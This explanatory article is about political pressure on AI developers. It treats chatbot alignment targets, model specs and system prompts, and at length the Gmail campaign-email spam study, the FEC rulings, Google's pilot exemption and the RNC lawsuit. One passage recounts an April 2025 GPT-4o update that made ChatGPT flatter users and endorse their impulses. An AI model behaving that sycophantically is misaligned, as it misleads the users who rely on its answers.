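# Political pressure on AI developers over the values their systems enforce

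## How values enter automated systems and who tries to change them

Political pressure on AI developers is the effort by politicians, governments, publishers and campaigners to change how software judges them. Most of these judgments are small and frequent. A spam filter puts a campaign's fundraising email in the inbox or the junk folder, a news service places one outlet's story above another's, and a chatbot sums up a senator's record in three sentences. These are automated judgments, which are decisions by software that sort, rank, label or describe people, organizations or their messages. An interested party is someone who gains or loses from such a judgment and presses for a different one.

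### Choices inside a filter and a ranking

A spam filter cannot work until somebody decides how bad each kind of mistake is. The software estimates the probability *p* that a message is spam. Blocking a wanted message does harm *a*, and delivering junk does harm *b*. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*a* from blocking and *pb* from delivering, so the filter should block when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the designer treats a lost message as nine times as bad as delivered junk, the filter blocks only when *p* is above 90 percent. If the two mistakes count equally, the threshold falls to 50 percent and the filter blocks far more mail. Data cannot determine the ratio of *a* to *b*. Somebody also has to define spam, since the same unrequested appeal for money is a nuisance to one recipient and political speech to another.

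A news ranking uses weights rather than the filter's threshold. It might add up weighted scores for relevance, freshness and the outlet's standing. A designer who doubles the weight on standing moves established newspapers up and newcomers down without looking at a single article.

Chatbots answer in prose on almost any subject, so their developers have to make many more such choices. The alignment target is the set of values and behaviors that a developer tries to make its system follow. Alignment is commonly described as acting in accordance with human intentions or values, but this description doesn't specify the target. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that nobody can say whether a system is aligned without saying for whom, how far and by what standard. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates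 the normative problem of choosing a target from the problems of finding out what people want and dealing with a target that shifts over time. Political pressure is mostly about the normative problem, though some complaints are about systems that miss a target nobody disputes.

### Where a chatbot's values sit

In a hypothetical example, a user asks a chatbot to rank four senators by honesty, and it puts Senator Marsh last. It cites a 2019 ethics fine and a vote to seal police disciplinary files, which it calls an attempt to hide misconduct. When another user asks it to rank four senators from the opposing party, it declines. Marsh's office writes to the developer to demand a change, which the developer could make at any of six points.

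**Training data.** A chatbot starts as a base model, which has learned to continue text by training on an enormous collection of documents. If most of the documents about Marsh are hostile editorials, the model will readily produce hostile phrases. The developer could add legislative and court records, or drop some of the editorials. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains its base models further on a smaller set of sample answers written by people or existing models, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The developer could add samples to this later set that describe each senator's record without ranking anyone.

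In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the developer scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, including correctness, safety, agreement with the developer's written rules and whether users like the answer. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. As an invented example, suppose an answer ranking the senators scores 0.9 for user approval and 0.2 for agreement with the rules, while an answer that only describes their records scores 0.4 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 on approval and 0.3 on the rules, the ranking scores higher, 0.69 to 0.55. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it scores lower, 0.48 to 0.70. That change in weights would resolve Marsh's complaint without anyone writing a rule about senators. Not all raters are human. Anthropic, the developer of the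 Claude chatbot, explained in *Claude's new constitution* that it uses Claude itself to rank possible answers for training.

A **model specification** is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. Anthropic's is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the company's intentions for Claude's values and behavior. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has separate rules for factual and moral questions. On factual questions, the model should rely on the best-supported evidence. On moral questions, it should generally give context and take no side, but it should plainly call fundamental human rights violations such as slavery wrong. (OpenAI revised the document again in December 2025 and August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).) The Marsh question could fall under either rule, since it is factual if honesty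 means the number of false statements on record and moral if honesty means character. OpenAI could resolve the complaint by adding one worked example that treats such rankings as moral questions.

The same document sets an order of authority for instructions. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from businesses that build products on the model, instructions from users, and guidelines that context alone can override. The objectivity rule has only user-level authority, so a business may have its chatbot argue one side. OpenAI gives the example of a business whose chatbot answers as an opponent of affirmative action. If Marsh came across the ranking in a product of that kind, the letter may have gone to the wrong company.

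**The system prompt.** A chatbot receives standing instructions before the user's message, and Anthropic publishes much of what it uses. The November 9, 2026 version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) directs the model to answer questions about politicians of every side with the same willingness, effort and tone. When a user asks for a judgment, the model is to give the arguments that real critics or supporters make, then a few sentences of the best case on the other side. The September 1 prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has no such passage on politicians, but it lets the model decline to give one-word answers about contested figures. For Marsh, one more sentence against ranking officials by character might be enough, though outsiders might not see it. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Fable 5.1 about ending abusive conversations,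 the model described rules missing from the published prompt. Willison's *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) concludes that crucial portions remain unpublished.

**Filters** are separate programs that inspect what goes into or comes out of the model. In Claude's consumer app, a filter can attach a reminder to the user's message or send the question to another model. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the rerouting filters on Claude Fable 5 conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they acted in under 5 percent of sessions on average. A filter for Marsh's complaint could return a fixed reply when a request to rank people appears next to a senator's name, but it would also block a student who wanted the senators listed by age.

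A developer sets rules for its customers in a **usage policy**. Anthropic's policy forbids deceptive political campaigns and false information about voting, and the company enforces it with automated classifiers and a team of investigators, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). A developer could forbid customers to publish AI-made scorecards of officials, but the chatbot would still rank Marsh last for anyone who asked in private.

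Developers often work at several of these points at once. Anthropic states the principle of equal depth for different political views in its constitution, rewards it in training and repeats it in the system prompt. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell which of these produced a given answer.

Most of the remedies open to Marsh would make the chatbot say less, and that choice also reflects values. OpenAI holds that refusing to discuss a polarizing subject is "itself a form of agenda" because it favors the status quo. The voter who wanted to know which senators had broken ethics rules would also lose information.

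### What takes an hour and what takes retraining

The best public evidence on how quickly a developer can change a deployed model's behavior comes from a nonpolitical failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. New training is slower. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since the model's launch the previous May, roughly one every ten weeks, and each required a new round of training on top of the base model.

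Developers can change a filter's threshold or a line of the usage policy as quickly as a prompt, although a filter for a new kind of content needs examples and testing first. A model specification can be edited in minutes, but the edit takes much longer to affect how the model behaves. OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually writes the text up to three months ahead of what its models do, and that training may lag behind. Changing what the base model learned from its original documents is slowest, because the developer has to repeat the most expensive stage of training or wait for the next model.

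So a developer under pressure will be tempted to start with the prompt. Changing it takes little work and is easy to reverse, but the change may not affect every product that uses the model. Changes to Claude's consumer prompts do not apply to the interface through which businesses use the model, according to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, so a business's product could still put Marsh last after the public chatbot had stopped doing so. For a lasting effect, the developer has to train the model. In its June 2026 system card, a report on a new model's safety, Anthropic described handling weaknesses in conversations about self-harm and child safety largely through prompt updates while it worked on the same problems in training.

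The drawback of training is that its results are hard to predict. The GPT-4o update included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought each change in the update looked beneficial alone, but it believes that together they weakened the main signal that had held flattery in check. Roose likewise wrote in *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here*, a New York Times article from July 2025, that a developer can rewrite its specification to please conservatives and still have no guarantee of the answers they want.

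### Three kinds of demand

Marsh's letter could ask for three quite different things.

It could ask the developer to correct a factual error. Perhaps the ethics board fined a different Marsh. Public records can settle that, and a developer that fixes the mistake gives up none of its values, because it was already aiming for accuracy.

It could ask for equal treatment. The chatbot ranked Marsh's colleagues but declined to rank the other party's senators. That looks like unequal treatment, which means applying a different rule to a group because of who its members are. But chatbots' answers vary from one run to the next, so a single pair of answers proves little. A better test is to ask the same question about both groups many times and compare the answers. Unequal outcomes, or different results for two groups, may arise even when one rule applies to both. If Marsh has more ethics findings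 than the others, for example, an evenhanded count will put Marsh last.

The letter could instead ask the developer to adopt Marsh's view of a contested question. Marsh holds that sealing the disciplinary files protected officers' families, while opponents hold that it protected bad officers. No record shows which description is right, and a developer that adopts either one moves its alignment target toward the views of an interested party.

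Anthropic's November prompt addresses each. Anthropic wants the model to state settled facts plainly, treat every side the same way, and give no verdict on what is "genuinely contested". Deciding what counts as settled is difficult. OpenAI faces the same difficulty when it asks for attention to each view in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, since someone has to judge the evidence and pick the reliable sources. Interested parties know this, and they have good reason to present a demand about a contested question as something more modest. Marsh's office, for example, is more likely to call the chatbot's description of the police files inaccurate or biased than to ask the developer to take its side.

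### Jawboning and other means of pressure

If the letter comes from a candidate who holds no office, it is a complaint, but if it comes from the chair of a committee that oversees the developer's industry, it may be jawboning, which is informal government pressure on a private company to change what it says, carries or removes. The term became familiar in disputes over social media, and Calvert (2026), in *The JAWBONE Act*, extends the concern to speech that AI systems generate. Calvert contrasts jawboning, which often happens in private calls and emails, with censorship by statute, which is public and which courts can review promptly. Duffield, in *Jawboning against Speech*, treats jawboning as censorship by proxy, while the Knight Institute's *Jawboning and the First Amendment* describes some of it as a legitimate part of governing and some as probably illegitimate and possibly unconstitutional.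 Coercion is a narrower term than jawboning. Unlike persuasion, it involves pressure that a reasonable recipient would take as a threat of official punishment.

Developers have reasons to consider political demands even when no one is threatening them. The OpenAI specification opens with three goals, one of which is to maintain the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI does not tell the model to pursue that goal, but it uses the opening goals to resolve ambiguities in the rules. Its legal, communications and global affairs staff are among those who give input on the text.

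People and groups that want to change a system's values publish studies that claim to find bias, file complaints with regulators, and sue. Developers now run bias evaluations of their own. A developer under pressure may also go to a regulator, as Google did when it asked whether it could lawfully run a Gmail pilot program for campaign email. Officials open investigations and issue subpoenas. Governments write conditions into their purchasing rules, penalize developers that refuse their terms, and in some countries can bar a product from the national market.

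## The Gmail spam study and what unequal outcomes prove

In July 2020 Representative Greg Steube, a Florida Republican, used a congressional hearing to ask Google's chief executive why Gmail was sending Steube's campaign emails to spam. At the time no published study had compared how spam filters handled the two parties' mail. That month four computer scientists at North Carolina State University began collecting data for one. *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022) reported that Gmail had sent most of the Republican candidates' email to spam and delivered nearly all of the Democrats'. Within a month the Republican National Committee (2022) and two allied committees had filed a complaint against Google based on the study.

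### What the researchers measured

The researchers opened 102 new email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They signed the accounts up to the mailing lists of 236 candidates: Joe Biden, Donald Trump, 78 people running for the Senate and 156 running for the House. Between July 1 and November 30, 2020, the accounts received 318,108 emails. In the baseline experiment, the researchers did not open, move or delete any messages in 66 of the accounts. They also varied the names, ages and genders on the accounts, which made no difference to the results.

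| Service | Right-wing email sent to spam | Left-wing email sent to spam | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 67.6% | 8.2% | 59.4, against the right |
| Outlook | 75.4% | 95.8% | 20.4, against the left |
| Yahoo | not published | not published | 14.2, against the left |

Retellings both understated and overstated these numbers. Axios' *Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails* (2022) turned the gap into a claim that Gmail was "more than 50% more likely" to mark a Republican email as spam, when it was about eight times as likely. The party committees said the rate for Republicans was 820 percent higher. The correct figure is 724 percent, because a rate 8.24 times as high is 724 percent higher.

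The choice of measure also affects which company looks worst. Gmail was 2.8 times as likely to deliver a Democratic message to the inbox as a Republican one. Outlook was 5.9 times as likely to deliver a Republican message as a Democratic one, because it let through only 4.2 percent of the Democrats' mail. By that ratio, Outlook was more lopsided. There were still good reasons to scrutinize Gmail most, since it had by far the largest gap in percentage points and the most users in the country. But the Fox News headline named only Gmail, as Techdirt's *Despite What Fox News Tells You, A New Study Did Not ‘Prove’* pointed out, and the article mentioned the other two services later.

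### Comparing similar emails

One party might write longer messages or use more capital letters than the other, and a filter might react to that. To check, the researchers used propensity score matching. They used each email's features to estimate the probability that it came from a given party, then paired it with an email from the other party that had nearly the same estimate. They dropped emails without a close match and compared spam rates among the rest.

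They ran seven of these comparisons for each service. One used ten features of an email's form, such as word count, links and images, and the other six each used the vocabulary of a group of topics, such as fundraising or political issues. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points in all seven, and shrank most in the comparisons on campaign events and political issues. Gmail had marked as spam almost every Republican email about Lindsey Graham, South Carolina or the "radical left", and the Democrats had sent few emails on those subjects to pair them with.

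Matching balances only the features that go into it. The researchers never matched form and topic together, and they did not match sender reputation, a filter's record of how a sender has behaved and how recipients have reacted. They reasoned that a filter was unlikely to mark a message as spam because of its server, since over 80 percent of each party's email went out through four large mailing services, two of which both parties used. In the published version they added that no email had failed two standard checks of a sender's identity. This partly answers Google (2022), which had objected, in its reply to the complaint, that the study ignored authentication. It is harder to dismiss Google's other objections, which were that the researchers had not examined the campaigns' own domains, how the campaigns built their mailing lists, or what other Gmail users had done with the same messages.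 In a limitations section missing from the preprint, the researchers concede that they could not measure how many users had marked a given email as spam or how many emails each campaign had sent.

Google also called 34 accounts too few to represent 1.5 billion users. This is a weak objection to the baseline results, because the 22 untouched Gmail accounts gave very similar results and a thousand more probably would have too. The bigger limitation is that untouched accounts don't represent the accounts most people have.

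### When users moved the mail

Most retellings left out the second experiment, in which the researchers acted like users. They split 12 more accounts on each service into three groups of four. In the first group, they read every email, including the spam, once a day. This changed little on any service.

In the second group, the researchers moved everything in the inbox to spam every five days. After five rounds, Gmail was marking 83.9 percent of Republican and 54.2 percent of Democratic email as spam. In the third group, they moved everything in the spam folder to the inbox. Gmail's rates began to fall after the first round, and after five they were 5.34 percent for Republicans and zero for Democrats. Outlook's rates fell by only 8.3 points for Republicans and 5 for Democrats under the same treatment.

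Four accounts is a small group, but a drop of 62 points is hard to explain if Gmail was set up to keep Republican email from people who wanted it. The default still mattered because, as Iqbal and colleagues noted, people seldom open their spam folders, and they can't move emails out of them without looking. A voter who signed up for the Republican lists on a new Gmail account and did nothing else would have missed about two emails in three.

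### One rule with very unequal results

The study measured unequal outcomes, but Google's accusers alleged that it treated Republicans unequally by applying a separate rule to them. In their complaint, the party committees allowed only two explanations, that Gmail's filter was far worse than its competitors' or that Google had deliberately biased it. A hypothetical example shows a third explanation.

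Since February 2024, Google's *Sender requirements and guidelines* have told senders to keep the share of their email that users report as spam below 0.3 percent. Google says that mail from senders who miss the requirements may go to the spam folder. The limit was published after the 2020 election, but it makes a convenient model. Suppose a filter has no information about party and only one rule, which sends all of a sender's mail to spam when users report more than 0.3 percent of it.

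In Campaigns & Elections' *What Potential Tech Biases Mean for Political Email Senders*, Andrew Lutts, the founder of an email company, listed using old lists, voter registration lists and lists from friends among political senders' common mistakes. Suppose that people who signed up for a campaign's list complain about 0.1 percent of its emails, and people whose addresses the campaign bought complain about 1.1 percent. A campaign that bought 15 percent of its addresses then has a complaint rate of 0.25 percent (0.85 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 1.1), and one that bought 25 percent has a rate of 0.35 percent. Suppose also that each party has ten campaigns, and that all of them send the same amount of email.

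| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns with 15% bought addresses | 9 | 3 |
| Campaigns with 25% bought addresses | 1 | 7 |
| Average complaint rate | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Share of email sent to spam | 10% | 70% |

The parties differ by six complaints per 10,000 emails, which produces a gap of 60 points because the limit happens to fall between the two kinds of campaign. Matching emails by content would not reveal the cause, since the gap would still be 60 points if all 20 campaigns sent the same appeal word for word. The gap would also appear in brand-new accounts, because the complaints came from other people. The test that the North Carolina researchers called ideal, in which both parties' candidates would send identical emails, would not reveal the cause either.

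Under unequal treatment, senders with the same complaint rate would get different results. If the operator held Party B to a limit of 0.2 percent, B's three more careful campaigns would go to spam while A's nine campaigns, with the same complaint rate, reached the inbox. To detect this, an investigator has to compare senders who are alike in everything the rule uses. Raising the limit to 0.4 percent for Party B alone would get all of B's mail delivered, but that would also be unequal treatment, in B's favor.

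A rule that ignores party can still be unfair. Suppose both parties' mailing lists were equally good, but many recipients marked Party B's email as spam because they disliked its politics. The filter would then penalize Party B's email even for people who had asked for it. Iqbal and colleagues suggested a version of this, that the filters might have learned from voters who marked campaign emails as spam. Deciding how much other people's complaints should count against a message the recipient signed up for is a value judgment, like deciding how much harm a lost message does.

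### Was it the filter or the senders?

Republican politicians treated the study as proof of intent. Senator Steve Daines wrote that it had exposed an "egregious attempt to tilt the scale" toward left-wing candidates. According to MediaPost, Muhammad Shahzad, one of the study's lead authors, told the Washington Post that the paper showed a bias under certain circumstances but contained nothing to show that anyone was deliberately trying to swing elections. Pixel Envy's *U.S. Consulting Firm Targeted Victory Likely Driver of Misguided Spam Filter Bias* quotes the interview at greater length. In that extract, Shahzad explained that the bias lay in the filters' "default behavior" with new accounts and shifted dramatically once the researchers simulated users' preferences. The researchers had also written in the paper that they had "no reason to believe" that the companies had acted deliberately.

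The authors' wording made the misreading easier. They called any difference in spam rates a bias, a word many readers take to mean prejudice. They also concluded in the preprint that a sender's political affiliation "appears to play some role" in the filter's decision, although their matching could not establish this. They changed the phrase to "may play some role" in the published version.

Still, the suspicion of unequal treatment had some basis. In a letter available from Vote Smart, Senator Josh Hawley reasonably asked Google why Gmail's gap was so much larger than its rivals' and why it widened as the election approached. The study's data suggest a possible answer to the second question. Gmail marked a larger share of each party's email as spam in weeks when that party sent more of it, with a correlation of 0.44 for Republicans and 0.45 for Democrats, where 1 would be a perfect match.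 A filter that reacted to volume and ignored party would produce this pattern. But the correlations are modest, and the Democrats' spam rate stayed under 15 percent throughout.

The Federal Election Commission (2023) cleared Google because campaign finance law depends on purpose, and it found that the study suggested "only a correlation" between party and spam. It also noted that Google had given no specific explanation for the disparity.

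The opposite leanings of Outlook and Yahoo don't establish that no company was secretly biased, as Techdirt inferred, because one company could rig its filter whatever the other two did. Google's defenders also can't explain the results only by saying that Republican campaigns were more careless senders. If that were the whole explanation, all three filters should have treated those campaigns worse, but Outlook and Yahoo treated them better. An explanation based on sender behavior also needs a difference between the services, such as Gmail giving more weight to users' complaints or having users who complain about different things. The second experiment offers some support for the first possibility, because Gmail responded far more strongly than the others when the researchers moved messages.

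Later evidence suggests that the two parties' senders can behave differently. Krebs on Security (2025) reported data from Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company that monitors spamtraps, addresses set up to catch unsolicited email. Senders typically hit them by buying lists or scraping addresses from the internet. Emails from WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, hit the company's traps far more often than emails from ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. The head of SURBL, a widely used blocklist, said its traps showed the same pattern. These data cover two fundraising platforms in 2025, so they cannot show how 236 candidates sent email in 2020. Krebs on Security also described the original study carelessly, calling it debunked and attributing it to political consultants.

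Findings about Google Search give some reason to doubt that the company favors Democrats in all its products. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) audited search results before the 2024 US presidential election. Google Search strongly favored topics that mattered more to Republican voters, while other search engines favored topics that mattered more to Democrats. However, search rankings are very different from spam filters, and the Gmail study covered a different election.

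Google could resolve most of the dispute with records that only it holds. An auditor could compare how much email Gmail sent to spam from Republican and Democratic campaigns with the same complaint rates, sending volumes and domain histories. If the gap disappeared, differences in how the campaigns mailed and how recipients reacted would explain it. A remaining gap would be much stronger evidence of unequal treatment than anything in the 2022 study. Google offered no such comparison in its reply to the complaint.

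## How Google came to exempt campaign emails from its spam filter

The Republican National Committee (RNC) and the party's Senate and House campaign committees cited the Gmail study in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law. Corporations may not contribute to candidates for federal office, and the ban covers free services as well as money. In the complaint, *Illegal In-Kind Contributions Made by Google to Biden For President* (2022), the committees argued that Gmail had provided a valuable service to Joe Biden and other Democrats by sending their opponents' email to spam. They asked the FEC to investigate and determine what the service was worth.

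The committees knew that their main obstacle was FEC precedent, under which a company that acts for commercial reasons makes no contribution, even when a candidate benefits. So they had to argue that no business reason could explain a gap as large as Gmail's, and the study was almost their only evidence.

Republican senators applied pressure at the same time. Hawley wrote to Google the day after the complaint, and on June 16 a group of Republican senators introduced the Political BIAS Emails Act. The bill would have stopped large email services from using filtering algorithms on campaign email unless the user had labeled it, for example as spam. It would also have required these services to tell campaigns, on request, what share of their email reached the primary inbox and how to increase it, according to Only Influencers' *Whew! Gmail's Campaign Guidelines for Political Email*. No Democrat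 had cosponsored the bill by early August, and Congress never passed it.

Later in June the RNC made a new complaint, which became the basis of its lawsuit. It said Gmail was sending its fundraising emails to spam for a few days at the end of each month. In Axios' *GOP's Gmail feud escalates* (2022), the RNC's chair, Ronna McDaniel, said these emails went to the party's most engaged supporters and that neither their content nor their frequency had changed. Google did not respond to the specifics, but its spokesperson said that Gmail did not filter by political affiliation and that the company had asked the FEC about a pilot program for political senders.

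### Why Google asked permission

On July 1, Google (2022) formally asked whether it could test exempting campaign email from most of Gmail's spam filtering. It needed an opinion because the exemption might violate the same ban that the RNC accused it of breaking. If a company gives a campaign a service for less than the usual price, the discount counts as a contribution, and getting more email into inboxes before an election could be worth a great deal. A company can rely on a favorable advisory opinion as long as it does what it described in its request. Google asked for an answer within 30 days because the midterm elections were close.

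Google gave mostly commercial reasons for the pilot. It wanted to learn whether users would receive more email they wanted, and campaigns were convenient to test because the FEC's registry made them easy to verify. But it also wrote that the pilot would "explore one way to address concerns about Google's approach on Gmail spam filtering" and keep those concerns from harming its brand. This statement, from Google's own lawyers, is the clearest evidence that the complaints influenced the pilot's design.

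The idea was unpopular with the public. The FEC received more than 2,600 comments, many from private citizens who were tired of political email, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Campaign Finance Policy and Email Spam Filtering* (2022). One commenter in the FEC's *AO 2022-14 (Google LLC) 7 Individual Comments* (2022) called politicians the nation's "most determined, egregious and malicious spammers". Another asked how Google would choose which organizations to exempt.

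The most detailed objection in that set came from Josh Nelson, the chief executive of Civic Shout. Nelson argued that Democrats had spent 20 years and tens of millions of dollars building lists of people who had agreed to receive email, while many Republican campaigns had ignored advice to do the same. Nelson concluded that an exemption open to both parties would help Republicans more and would therefore be an illegal contribution to them. The committees had used the same reasoning against the filter itself, treating its unequal outcomes as a gift to Democrats.

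Nelson also pointed out that Google had made its request 15 days after the senators introduced their bill, and called the two plans nearly identical. Both centered on letting the recipient decide instead of an algorithm, and both would have given campaigns data about their email delivery. However, Google's plan was voluntary and temporary, covered only federal committees, and let Google set the entry requirements. Google also kept control of the filter and could withdraw the exemption, which the bill would not have allowed.

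### The 4–1 vote

On August 11 the commissioners considered two draft answers. One concluded that the pilot would be an illegal contribution because it departed from Google's normal business and helped only some users. The other became the FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2022-14* (2022), which approved the plan.

The majority began with price. In 1996 the FEC had refused to let CompuServe, an early online service, give candidates free accounts for which other customers paid. In 2004 it had allowed Meetup, a website for arranging local gatherings, to offer campaigns a basic service that was free to everyone. Google charged nobody for spam filtering, so the majority compared it to Meetup and found no discount. (If Google ever charged other bulk senders for a similar upgrade, it could no longer rely on the opinion.)

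The majority still had to address the exclusion of ordinary senders. It relied on a 2018 opinion that let Microsoft give political customers extra account security at no charge, because doing so would protect Microsoft's reputation and give it useful data on attacks. Google likewise stood to protect its brand and gather data. It also said it might later extend the features to government agencies, nonprofits and senders of class-action notices. The majority therefore found that Google was treating similar senders alike, for commercial reasons.

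Ellen Weintraub, the Democrat who cast the only vote against, objected to "a unique benefit offered to political committees, and only to political committees". She had the better argument on this point. Microsoft had also offered its security program to election-related nonprofits and vendors, while Google had said only that it might someday include other senders. The pilot ended without them, and the program Google opened in 2026 also excludes nonpolitical senders. But the majority reasonably replied that the law forbids gifts meant to influence elections and does not require a company to treat every sender the same.

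An opinion needs four votes, so the three Republicans could not approve the plan alone. Dara Lindenbaum, a Democrat, cast the fourth vote, though she admitted she shared the commenters' reluctance, according to The Hill's *Google gets FEC approval to let campaign emails bypass spam filters*. She thought the law and the FEC's earlier decisions permitted the program. The third Democrat, Shana Broussard, abstained.

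Under the majority's reasoning, an interested party can, oddly, help make a concession to itself lawful by accusing a company of bias loudly enough. The accusations threaten the company's reputation, and protecting that reputation is a commercial purpose for making the concession.

### What the pilot changed

The pilot opened on September 13, 2022, to FEC-registered candid
committees, party committees and leadership PACs, which are political action committees that officeholders typically use to support other candidates. State and local candidates, advocacy groups and most other PACs could not join. Many people had expected the program to cover every political sender, according to Word to the Wise's *Gmail Program for Election Mail* (2022).

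To join the pilot, a committee applied from the email address in its FEC filings and gave its FEC identification number. It had to use technical standards that prove which domain sent a message, meet a reputation threshold, let Google scan its links, and include a one-click unsubscribe option that it honored within 24 hours. Lantz (2022), in *Gmail Political Pilot Program*, had expected the program to help spammers and was relieved to find the requirements strict. Google still screened participants' email for phishing, malware and illegal content.

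For everything else, each recipient's own choices replaced the general filter:

| | Ordinary bulk email | Email from a pilot participant |
|---|---|---|
| First message | The filter predicts whether it is spam | It goes to the inbox with a prominent notice asking whether the user wants more |
| User does nothing | The filter judges each later message | Later messages also go to the inbox |
| User opts out or reports spam | Later messages generally go to that user's spam folder, and the filter learns from the report | Later messages go to that user's spam folder |
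| Data for the sender | Reputation and authentication results | The same, plus the percentage of messages that reached the inbox |

In the pilot, even a thousand complaints about a campaign would not by themselves keep its email out of the next recipient's inbox, unless Google removed the campaign for breaking the program's rules. Other people's complaints therefore had almost no weight. This would also have removed most of the gap between the two parties in the earlier example, as long as the campaigns with bought addresses met the entry requirements.

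Recipients had to stop unwanted campaign emails themselves. Google acknowledged that it could not tell whether a person had signed up for a campaign's list or the campaign had obtained the address elsewhere. It used the notice to find out, but only after the email had arrived. Because Google treated a lack of response as consent, a person whose address had reached 40 campaigns would have had to opt out 40 times.

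Google told the Washington Post that more than 100 committees from both parties joined the exemption program. The RNC did not, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Google To Stop Exempting Campaign Email From Automated Spam Detection*. The RNC had made the most prominent complaint, but because it didn't take part, its experience can't show whether the exemption would have solved the problem.

The pilot ended on January 31, 2023, as Google had always planned. Its lawyers disclosed the decision not to extend it in the filing that asked a judge to dismiss the RNC's lawsuit. Google was "evaluating next steps", according to an Axios report quoted in Spam Resource's *Gmail Verified (Political) Sender Program Pilot Shutting Down* (2023).

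Google had told the FEC that it would collect feedback from senders and users to decide whether the features were worth keeping. Its help page, *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*, gives the dates and technical rules but no delivery rates, opt-out rates or complaint figures. Those numbers could have helped settle the argument over the original study. If people who received both parties' email in their inboxes had opted out of Republican lists far more often, the filter would have looked like a fair predictor of what they wanted, while similar opt-out rates would have supported the Republicans' complaint.

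### The complaint and the lawsuit fail

The FEC had by then rejected the original complaint. On January 10, 2023, all six commissioners, Republicans included, voted to find no reason to believe that Google had broken the law. They concluded that Google had credibly explained that it applied the filter neutrally and for a commercial purpose (FEC, *MUR 7991*, 2023). The same test had now protected both Google's filtering of campaign email and its decision to stop, since it had commercial reasons for each.

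The RNC also sued Google in a California federal court in October 2022, while the pilot was running. The suit relied on state laws rather than campaign finance law, and on the RNC's own emails rather than the study's. It alleged that Gmail had sent the RNC's emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September 2022.

Judge Daniel Calabretta dismissed the case and called the RNC's claims "pure speculation", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026). After an initial dismissal, the RNC had strengthened its case by adding that Gmail had stopped diverting its emails to spam once it sued, even though it was sending more of them before the November election, and that Google's own data put the RNC's spam rate within the suggested limits. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over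 Gmail’s Spam Filter*, quotes these additions but finds the evidence of partisan bias unconvincing.

The RNC's low complaint rate deserves more attention, because a sender whose email goes to spam despite few complaints offers something close to the comparison that could reveal unequal treatment. But CaptainDNS's *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails* (2026) explains that Google calculates the rate from messages that reached the inboxes of engaged users, so it can look low when Gmail has already put much of a sender's email in spam. The RNC's figure is therefore least informative about the days in dispute. It is also unclear why the diversions to spam ended, since Google could have changed the filter or the RNC could have changed how it sent email. The RNC did say that it had targeted people who had engaged with its emails more recently and more often.

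No court tested these facts. Calabretta threw the case out for good in July 2024 because the RNC's allegations, even if true, did not add up to a violation of the laws it had cited. Google did not win on every point, since the judge rejected its defense under Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from many lawsuits over how they handle other people's content. On January 16, 2026 a federal appeals court agreed that the claims failed. The Ninth Circuit's *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026) deals with five of them:

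| Claim under California law | Why the judges rejected it |
|---|---|
| Google broke the duties of a common carrier, a business that carries people, goods or messages for the public | Filtering is a service to Gmail users, and the RNC said it was not one |
| Google negligently interfered with the RNC's fundraising | Google owed the RNC no duty of care, and creating one could discourage useful spam filtering |
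| Google discriminated against the RNC in violation of the Unruh Civil Rights Act | The RNC had not done business with Gmail or tried to sign up |
| Google competed unfairly, so a court should order it to stop | The RNC itself said that the diversions had stopped in October 2022 |
| Google deliberately interfered with the RNC's fundraising | This requires a separate unlawful act, and the RNC had not shown one |

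The ruling does not bind later courts. Most of the claims failed partly because the RNC sent email to Gmail users but was not one itself, so the judges did not decide whether a user who missed wanted email could sue. If Google did change its filter after the RNC sued, the change helped it avoid a court order, which means a plaintiff can lose a case because the defendant has already done what the plaintiff wanted.

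### WinRed and the letter from the FTC

The dispute resumed in the summer of 2025. Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, told Google on June 30 that Gmail was marking emails with WinRed fundraising links as spam. In July Google's support staff acknowledged that Gmail was flagging the links as suspicious and showing users a red warning banner. The firm said that emails with links to the Democrats' ActBlue were not flagged. The New York Post published the firm's memo on August 13.

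Fifteen days later Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to Google's chief executive. His letter (FTC, 2025) relied on consumer protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Ferguson argued that people expect to hear from the candidates they choose and that a partisan filter could harm them. He warned that violations could lead to an investigation and enforcement.

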